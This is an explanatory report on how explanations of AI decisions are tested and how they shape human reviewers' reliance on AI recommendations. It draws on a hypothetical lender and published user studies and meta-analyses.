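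## How explanations are tested and why findings about their usefulness are unreliable

Suppose the lender wants to know whether showing its loan officers SHAP scores will help them catch more bad refusals. Somebody has to test this, because it can't be worked out from the formula for the scores. Researchers have published many tests of explanations, but few measure whether people make better decisions, and many of those few have flaws that make their results hard to use.

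### Three kinds of test

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted these tests into three kinds, and researchers still use their scheme.

| Kind of test | Who takes part | What the lender would do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ("functionally grounded") | Nobody | Compute how closely the scores follow the model |
| Simplified task ("human-grounded") | Usually lay people | Pay online participants to guess the model's decision from the explanation |
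| Real task ("application-grounded") | The intended users | Have loan officers decide real applications with and without the explanation |

The tests further down the table require more resources but reveal more about the officers. Most researchers run only the first kind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, while 11 percent included a user study. The percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

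The same study also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44 percent said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Using that method, the lender would have accepted the explanation that attributed a refusal to debt when the postcode had caused it.

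### Deleting the inputs that score highest

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so automatic measures look for indirect signs. A common one involves deleting inputs. If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing those at the top should change the output a lot. For the applicant with a 19 percent risk, it works like this:

1. The software ranks the features by their scores in the explanation.
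2. It replaces the top feature with a typical value and runs the model again.
3. It replaces the next feature as well, and continues down the list.
4. It averages how far the output has moved from 19 percent at each step. A larger average counts as a better explanation.

Suppose one explanation ranks postcode first, then debt, then income, and another ranks debt first, then income, then postcode.

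| Features deleted | Risk, postcode ranked first | Risk, debt ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8% | 18% |
| Two | 7% | 17% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |
| Average change from 19% | 12 points | 5.3 points |

The measure works here because the explanation that misled the officer gets the lower mark. But the result depends on how the software "deletes" a value. If it sets income to zero instead of a typical value, it creates an applicant unlike anyone in the loan records, and the model might output 45 percent, a change of 26 points. An explanation that wrongly put income first would then get a higher mark than the faithful one.

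Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, list this sensitivity among the measure's known limits. They add that results can differ between predicted classes and that different versions of the measure can give conflicting results. At the lender, for example, results could differ by class because filling an approved applicant's file with typical values may produce another file that the model would approve. The output would then hardly change, and even a faithful explanation would score poorly.

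The measure can also mislead when inputs are redundant. If a model refuses anyone with a missed payment in either of two databases, and an applicant has one in both, deleting one record doesn't change the decision, although both count against the applicant. Using the measure on LIME or SHAP is also somewhat circular, because both compute their scores by replacing features. If the test uses the same replacement values, it partly favours these methods because it repeats their own procedure.

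Researchers can test an explanation without deleting inputs by creating artificial data in which they know which input determines the right answer, then checking whether the explanation points to it. This assumes that an accurate model uses that input, but the model may have learned another way to get the right answer.

All these measures leave out what the explanation is for. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticises how researchers now test explanations against nearly every task-independent criterion they can think of.

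### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, using a query they developed with a librarian over three months. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or human feedback in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported a human study.

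The true share is almost certainly higher. The search accepted phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) had already counted 220 papers with user studies by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607, which would be about 3 percent of Suh's total. One member of Suh's team concedes in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that deciding whether a paper uses human evaluators "gets messy real fast". Human tests are still scarce, though. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, 93 percent of papers would still lack one.

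The studies that do exist are often poor. Thirteen of Suh's 128 studies didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to real ones. A baseline is a group that works without the explanation. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. If the lender's officers did better with SHAP scores than without, the scores might have informed them, or the extra text might just have made them look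 at the file for longer. Adding a placebo group would help show which explanation is right.

### Satisfied readers who learned nothing

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether the answers can distinguish a useful explanation from a placebo.

The researchers recruited 189 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third of the participants saw nothing else. Another third also read a placebo explanation that only restated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The rest read a real explanation,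 for example that a person with a long life ahead should wait because monthly payments will be higher. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| Real explanation | 2.52 years |

People given real explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebo explanations, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the real explanations.

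The advantage of real explanations over none is less certain. The difference in errors narrowly missed significance, although the group with real explanations earned significantly higher bonuses. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, to teach the rules behind a pension calculator. So the experiment is good evidence against satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't show that people would learn from scores computed by software.

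People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this is because people who did well felt better about everything they were shown, in which case the ratings reflect their success more than the quality of the explanations.

### Simplified tasks and stand-in participants

In many human tests, participants predict what the model will do, a task researchers call forward simulation. A loan officer has to judge whether the model's decision is right, and an officer who correctly predicts that the model will refuse everyone from a certain district could still confirm each refusal.

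Researchers use such proxy tasks because they are cheap and easy to score, but the results may not apply to real decisions. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which concluded that neither people's opinions nor their understanding of the model reliably predicts how well an explanation helps people and AI decide together. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps helped less often when the task was about the image, as a doctor's usually is, than when it was about the AI.

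The participants are often stand-ins as well. Suh and colleagues found many studies that recruited college students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. This can change the result, because experts can fall back on their own knowledge. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made them less accurate, and non-experts' accuracy fell most. A study with lay people might therefore overstate how much a bad explanation would harm an experienced loan officer, or how much a good one would help.

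Asking paid online workers to rate their own expertise isn't a reliable way to judge their skill. In an earlier experiment, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site. The workers rated themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, but the researchers found no evidence that these ratings were related to how well they played. The researchers also had to change how they paid workers. In a pilot, workers earned a bonus only for puzzles solved without a mistake, which gave them little reason to think carefully after the first error. The researchers then switched to deducting a fifth of the bonus per mistake.

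### Samples without a reason

Most of the 220 studies in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* gave no reason for the number of people they tested, and most generalised beyond the group they had studied. The number matters because people differ a lot. To compare two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n\approx\frac{12.4\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people in each, where σ is the spread of individual results (the standard deviation) and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 12.4 follows from accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. Halving *d* quadruples the number of people. Baer and colleagues did this calculation before their experiment. They expected a spread of 17.3 percentage points and wanted to detect a difference of 8.6, which required 50 people per group.

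A study that skips this step can still test afterwards whether its result might be due to chance, which is especially important when it has few participants. For example, doctors at a hospital might correctly diagnose 14 of 20 scans (70 percent) without heat maps and 17 of 20 similar scans (85 percent) with them. Even if the maps made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. Questionnaires in medical studies have another weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies of how people interact with computers have checked whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure.

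These flaws add noise and also skew the findings, since studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger benefits. Collins, who has read hundreds of experimental papers on human-AI interaction, argues in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that people should question any experimental field that hasn't adjusted its practices in the last decade.

### Does a more faithful explanation help people understand?

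Automatic tests are worthwhile for oversight only if a better faithfulness score means people understand the model better. Earlier studies compared different explanation methods and mostly found no clear link, but those methods also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues varied only the faithfulness of the explanations in their experiment.

They created wavy curves of 200 points. They added a bump or dip 30 points long somewhere in each curve, and this determined whether a simulated AI assigned the curve to class A or class B. The rest of the curve had bumps and dips of similar size, so participants could hardly tell which one counted on their own. To help them, a heat map highlighted part of the curve. For a quarter of the 200 participants, it covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, it was shifted sideways so that it covered 85, 70 or 55 percent of that stretch.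 Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's class for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness did matter. A map that was about nine points off target left people barely better than guessing, and moving it further made no meaningful difference. This suggests a threshold between 70 and 100 percent, below which the explanation is hardly any use. The experiment couldn't settle whether 85 percent is good enough, because the results were compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points compared with a perfect map.

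The reason is that participants varied more than expected. With the spread that Baer and colleagues observed in these two groups, the formula above gives about 125 people per group to detect a difference of 6.6 points. A carefully planned study can therefore be too small to distinguish 85 percent from 100 percent, so the many studies without a plan are unlikely to detect the modest differences between explanation methods.

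Even with a perfect map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 percent of the classes correctly, and 11 of those 23 couldn't correctly name the pattern the AI used. Some participants described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve underneath. Similarly, an officer at the lender may read that the postcode contributed 11 points and still not work out how the model uses postcodes.

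People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55 percent overlap, where predictions were close to guessing, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Self-ratings were related to performance mainly when the map was fully correct, and even then mostly among people who were already doing well. An officer given a bad explanation may therefore be unable to report that it is bad.

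The experiment used one artificial task with one kind of error. It had no group without a map, so it is unclear whether the map at 70 percent was useless or drew people to the wrong place. An overlap of 85 percent also doesn't correspond to any particular score on the deletion measure. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to fix badly unfaithful explanations, but no reason to assume that a slightly better automatic score will help anyone.

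### The fraud analysts

Experiments with real users avoid many of these problems, but they are rare and their results can still conflict. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who accept or decline payments at an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each payment for fraud risk, and the analysts review those with inconclusive scores. The researchers selected past payments with known outcomes so that half were fraudulent.

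The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Good payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
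| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but no more accurate than a coin toss, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations have a worse effect than people hope, but are better than showing the score alone and save time compared with showing only the data. The analysts' preferences were a poor guide here too, as they rated TreeInterpreter most positively although it had the lowest accuracy of the three explanation methods.

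The gain over the score alone may not be real. It wasn't statistically significant for any of the three methods, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of eight or nine. The harm from the score is also uncertain, because they accepted a 10 percent risk of finding an effect where none existed, instead of the usual 5. The explanations always came last, after the analysts had reviewed hundreds of payments, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The study also had no placebo, so nobody can tell whether the content of the explanations mattered.

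Amarasinghe and colleagues later studied a similar fraud task in conditions closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023), from the same research group, makes the broader claim that popular general-purpose methods don't improve people's performance in the real uses that motivated them.

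The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The figures from Jesus and colleagues are compatible with explanations adding nothing to accuracy. The studies differed mainly in how much weight the researchers gave to a difference that could have been chance, and in how closely the task resembled the job. However, the later result doesn't prove that explanations can't help, because fraud analysts who spend under a minute on a payment have little time to use an explanation, and a loan officer may have more.

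A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation also can't show whether something simpler would have worked better. The AIhub article describes an experiment on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Highlighting passages in the paper that resembled the reviewer's own work helped participants more than either an explanation of the model or no highlighting.

### A study the lender could rely on

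The lender can avoid most of these flaws, though doing so has drawbacks. Its own loan officers should take part, using their usual screens. Each officer should receive files in four versions, in random order: the application alone, with the model's recommendation, with the recommendation and a placebo, and with the recommendation and the real explanation. The placebo could be a sentence that only restates the risk figure. No officer should see the same application twice.

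The lender also needs to know which recommendations are wrong. This is harder for loans than for payments, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can plant indisputable errors in some files, such as another person's missed payments, that an officer could discover from the bank statements. It can then count how many faulty recommendations the officers overturn, and how many sound ones. It can also ask about satisfaction, but should report those answers separately. Before anyone sees a result, the lender should write down the measures, the number of files and the smallest improvement that would justify using the explanations. Baer and colleagues registered such a plan in advance and published their data.

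Suppose officers catch 60 percent of faulty recommendations without the explanation, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 70 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the lender needs about 350 faulty recommendations per version, or 1,400 in all. At ten minutes per file and €50 an hour for an officer's time, the total cost depends mostly on how common the faults are.

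| Share of faulty recommendations | Files | Officer hours | Cost of officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,800 | 467 | about €23,000 |
| One in ten | 14,000 | 2,333 | about €117,000 |

The cheaper design is less realistic, because officers who find a fault in every second file will become more suspicious than they would be at work. Twenty officers could finish it in about three working days each. Preparing the files and analysing the results would cost extra, and the sample may need to be larger if officers respond to explanations very differently.

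By comparison, Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total. The fraud analysts spent about 17 hours on their decisions, estimated from the average time and number of payments in each condition. So the lender's study would cost far more than most published ones, but much less than the losses from a few bad loans or a discrimination case.

The lender can save money by using the cheap tests to reject explanations before any officer sees them. A deletion test with sensible stand-in values might expose an explanation that ignores the postcode. A short online experiment with a placebo group could then show whether people can learn anything about the model from the remaining explanations. Baer and colleagues argue that an explanation which fails to help people predict the model in a simple, controlled task is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Passing such a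 test is much weaker evidence that an explanation will be useful, so the lender would still need to test it with its officers. A lender with only three or four officers could share the study with other lenders that use the same model, or ask the provider to run it before the sale.

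## What explanations do to the judgement of the people who check AI

A person who uses an AI system, such as a loan officer, can both follow its wrong recommendations, which researchers call over-reliance, and reject its right ones, which they call under-reliance.

| | The officer follows | The officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Sound decision | Under-reliance |
| The AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

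Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued that an explanation should give people the right amount of trust in an AI, because with too much they miss its errors and with too little they ignore its good advice. If an explanation only makes officers more likely to agree with the AI, they will ignore good advice less often but miss more errors.

Both mistakes are common. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher described the opposite problem among fact-checkers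 who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone would have done, because they sometimes overrode it even at 95 percent.

### More trust, same accuracy

Suppose the lender's officers review 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. An explanation then makes them more willing to follow the model.

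| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 640 | 720 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 120 | 40 |
| All recommendations followed | 72% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 76% |

The officers trust the model more and are exactly as accurate as before, but they catch a third as many errors. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people follow a share *f*ᵣ of its right recommendations and *f*ᵥ of its wrong ones, then

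$$\text{accuracy}=p\,f_r+(1-p)(1-f_v)$$

When *p* is 80 percent, following ten percentage points more of the right recommendations offsets the accuracy lost by following forty points more of the wrong ones. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would be correct 80 percent of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in either column of the table. A lender that measures only accuracy could therefore conclude that an explanation had improved oversight when it had led officers to stop checking the recommendations.

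### What the experiments add up to

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. In each, people chose between predefined options, and Haag compared how often they were correct. The results are standardised effects:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{average accuracy with explained AI}-\text{average accuracy in the comparison group}}{\text{spread of individual accuracy}}$$

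If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 1 means 15 points. The last column below assumes this standard deviation for illustration only.

| Comparison | Effect | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 7.8 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.7 |
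| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| – all except the high-risk studies | 0.07 | 1.1 |

People did clearly better with explained AI than without any help, but most of that benefit seems to come from the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction brought an improvement of only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), and the interval only just excludes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the interval is −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero.

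The rise from 0.05 to 0.28 is a good reason to distrust the more favourable studies. In the comparison with no help at all, studies with a low risk of bias reported a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), so the rise isn't simply due to careless researchers finding larger effects of everything. Haag was also fairly lenient, and rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance.

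The form of the explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The lender therefore has little reason to expect that switching from SHAP scores to counterfactuals would solve the problem.

Despite these averages, explanations could still help a lot in some jobs and do harm in others. Haag found moderate variation between studies, most of it due to five unusual results. Accuracy figures also don't show the trade-off in the lender's table, and Haag did not analyse how often people followed wrong advice. Some of the "AI alone" groups also saw a confidence score, which may have made explanations look less useful than they would have if those groups had seen only the prediction.

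Explanations seem to be associated with greater trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. They call this moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite. The square of the correlation is about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

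Even a weak link is larger than the effect on accuracy. A correlation *r* corresponds to a standardised difference of roughly

$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{0.392}{0.981}\approx 0.40$$

between two equally large groups, compared with Haag's 0.09. This comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies, and many of the trust studies relied on questionnaires. People who like a system may give high marks to both its explanations and its trustworthiness. The correlation also can't show whether the extra trust went to systems, or recommendations, that deserved it.

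### A written case for rejecting a proposal

Most of these experiments used simplified tasks, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a real competition. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, had asked for proposals to make healthcare fairer. The researchers had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 of the proposals, which produced 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative.

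The researchers have since revised their conclusions twice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is the second version, and *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest.

| Version | Effect of adding a narrative | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often. On objective criteria there was no difference. | AI can standardise objective checks, but subjective ones need human judgement. |
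| 2025 | Evaluators followed the AI more, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. | Explanations meant to strengthen judgement increase reliance. Both kinds of AI help still beat working alone. |
| 2026 | Evaluators wrongly rejected substantially more proposals. | Recommendations alone improve decisions, and recommendations with narratives don't. |

The first version was fairly hopeful. When the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more overrode it more often, particularly if they had a narrative, and the researchers took this as a sign of scrutiny. The latest version instead concludes that narratives suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects bad advice, because people read the text rather than checking the proposal.

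This finding warrants some caution because it changed so much between analyses of the same experiment. In both later versions, narratives made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation but didn't improve their decisions any more than the recommendation alone did. The two versions differ on whether people decide better with explained AI than with no AI, so the lender shouldn't base a policy on the claim that narratives cancel the benefit entirely.

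Four experts set the standard of correctness by deciding which proposals should have advanced, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study's latest version by the technology company Okoone. A "wrong" rejection is therefore one that those four people disagreed with, and nobody knows whether the proposal would have succeeded. Okoone also reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who worked alone. Most of the influence seems to have come from the recommendation itself, while the narrative mainly affected rejections.

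That is bad news for loan applicants. A written case for refusal gives the officer a ready-made reason to put in the file.

### Knowledge that only the person has

An officer may have information that the model lacks, such as an applicant's ten years of on-time rent payments. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tests whether people still use such information after reading a model's reasoning.

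The researchers had 752 online participants act as hiring managers. Each CV had ratings for education and experience, and participants learned from ten past decisions which candidates to hire. In the first 20 cases, they had the same information as the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more towards the right answer than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. In every case, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Depending on their group, they saw none of the AI's reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one.

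| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did. Those who read its reasoning reduced their reliance by less and benefited less from the extra rating. A longer text was no more persuasive than a short one, so cutting the lender's two pages of reasoning to a paragraph probably wouldn't help.

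The harm is smaller than the paper's title suggests. People in every group used their extra knowledge and became much more accurate. Reasoning had also modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 cases, when trusting the AI was a good idea, so the people who saw it improved less partly because they started out more accurate. The participants were not experienced recruiters, and Chen and colleagues say that experts could be more resistant, or could be more easily swayed by reasoning in their own field's jargon.

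*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

Expertise offered much less protection in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, where the choices had no single right answer. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. When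 asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so nobody can call this over-reliance, but it is a problem for any organisation that treats an officer's written reasons as proof of independent review. The officer may sincerely offer the model's argument as their own, and a supervisor who reads the file would wrongly conclude that the officer and the model had reached their judgements separately.

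### Where hospital planners looked

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye tracking to study how explanations affect people's attention. They built a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are working. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, each reviewed six suggestions with explanations and six without.

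The explanations were short phrases, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They were probably faithful, because the system followed explicit rules and each phrase named the problem that the suggestion reduced most.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
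| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The staff looked more at the advice and less at the shift plan, where they would notice a bad suggestion. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That may be true, and it would save planners time, but early over-reliance would look the same. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it didn't compare how people handled good and bad suggestions.

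Acceptance and confidence hardly changed, though with 16 people the study could easily have missed a moderate change in either. It still shows that an explanation can change how people check without changing their decisions. A lender that looked only at its officers' decisions wouldn't notice the change in checking until the model started making unusual errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

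An officer with a queue of files can't check everything. It makes sense to check a recommendation if

$$q\,b>c$$

where *q* is the probability that the officer thinks it is wrong, *b* is the value of catching an error and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the officer considers a caught error worth an hour's work and needs ten minutes to check a file. If one recommendation in five seems likely to be wrong, checking is worth 12 minutes on average and costs ten, so the officer checks.

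A persuasive explanation lowers *q*. If the officer now suspects only one recommendation in twenty, checking is worth three minutes, less than it takes, so the officer stops. A useful explanation lowers *c* by making checking faster. If the officer learns from it that the refusal rests on two missed payments, and which page of the bank statement records them, checking takes two minutes and is worthwhile even at one in twenty.

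A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and how much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. They made an effort when it was worthwhile, rather than simply believing the AI.

Providing sources is an obvious way to make answers easier to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite work by Kim and colleagues in which language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Early results from the MIT Solve experiment are consistent with this, since narratives increased compliance only on subjective criteria, where evaluators had nothing to check them against.

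However, the officer can verify only that the payments were missed, not that they caused the refusal. A button that reruns the model with a different postcode would be more useful for checking the cause than another paragraph of text.

The overseer may also be another AI system, for which reading takes little time, but more text isn't necessarily more evidence. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, reading the reasoning hardly helped a language model that checked answers. An AI overseer can also make both mistakes in the four-cell table. If it found something suspicious in every long record, it would catch all the errors but also reject a great deal of sound work, so the lender would have to count both.

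### Reasons on both sides

If a one-sided case persuades people regardless of its merits, adding the other side might make them think more carefully. Palod and colleagues tested this on 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to problems related to a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four were right and four wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

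| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

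In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that only two-sided explanations help people tell them apart. People who saw only the answer did worst. They also had the highest rate of what the researchers call false trust, with 47.3 percent of the answers they accepted being wrong, compared with 40.9 percent for people who saw two-sided explanations.

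Two-sided explanations did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most for oversight. However, the paper's main text reports no significance tests. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 54.2 and 46.9 percent roughly three times in ten. The result justifies a larger experiment but not yet a redesign of the officers' screens.

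People rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, although a different model had written them afterwards, compared with 56.5 percent for the AI's actual reasoning. When they found the actual reasoning unhelpful, they accepted few answers and their judgements were correct 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent when they found it helpful. Confused reasoning may have served as a warning. If so, a lender that uses a language model to tidy up the reasoning would remove useful evidence.

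*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a more radical version of the idea, which gives people evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. It found no significant improvement in their decisions, and people engaged little with the evidence. This would be expected if the effort of checking matters, because two arguments take longer to read than one and are no easier to verify. An officer would gain more from one checkable fact against the refusal than from a page of arguments on both sides.

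### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another common proposal is for the officer to decide before seeing the recommendation, so that it can't shape their first impression. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Palod and colleagues cite, found that designs that force people to think for themselves can reduce over-reliance.

The hiring experiment is the main evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. All 752 participants decided first, and the buttons stayed locked for five seconds to prevent rushed answers, yet those who saw the AI's reasoning still moved towards its answer too readily. Deciding first may have reduced over-reliance, but everyone in the experiment did so, leaving no comparison group to test this.

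Deciding first also gives the lender a record of what the officer thought before the model influenced them, which is useful even if deciding first doesn't change anyone's mind. Suppose that in 50 of the files with planted errors, the officers' first decisions were right and the model was wrong. If they switched to the model's answer in 20 of those, over-reliance reversed 40 percent of their correct first decisions in these files. The lender can compute the same figure for under-reliance from files where the officer was wrong at first and the model was right. Without the first decision, the lender can't separate officers who were misled by the model from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

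The drawback is that decisions take longer, because the officer has to read the whole file before seeing the recommendation. The lender may have bought the system to make decisions faster.

### A confidence figure instead of reasons

A lender could also replace the explanation with a number indicating how likely the model is to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when it gave only its confidence.

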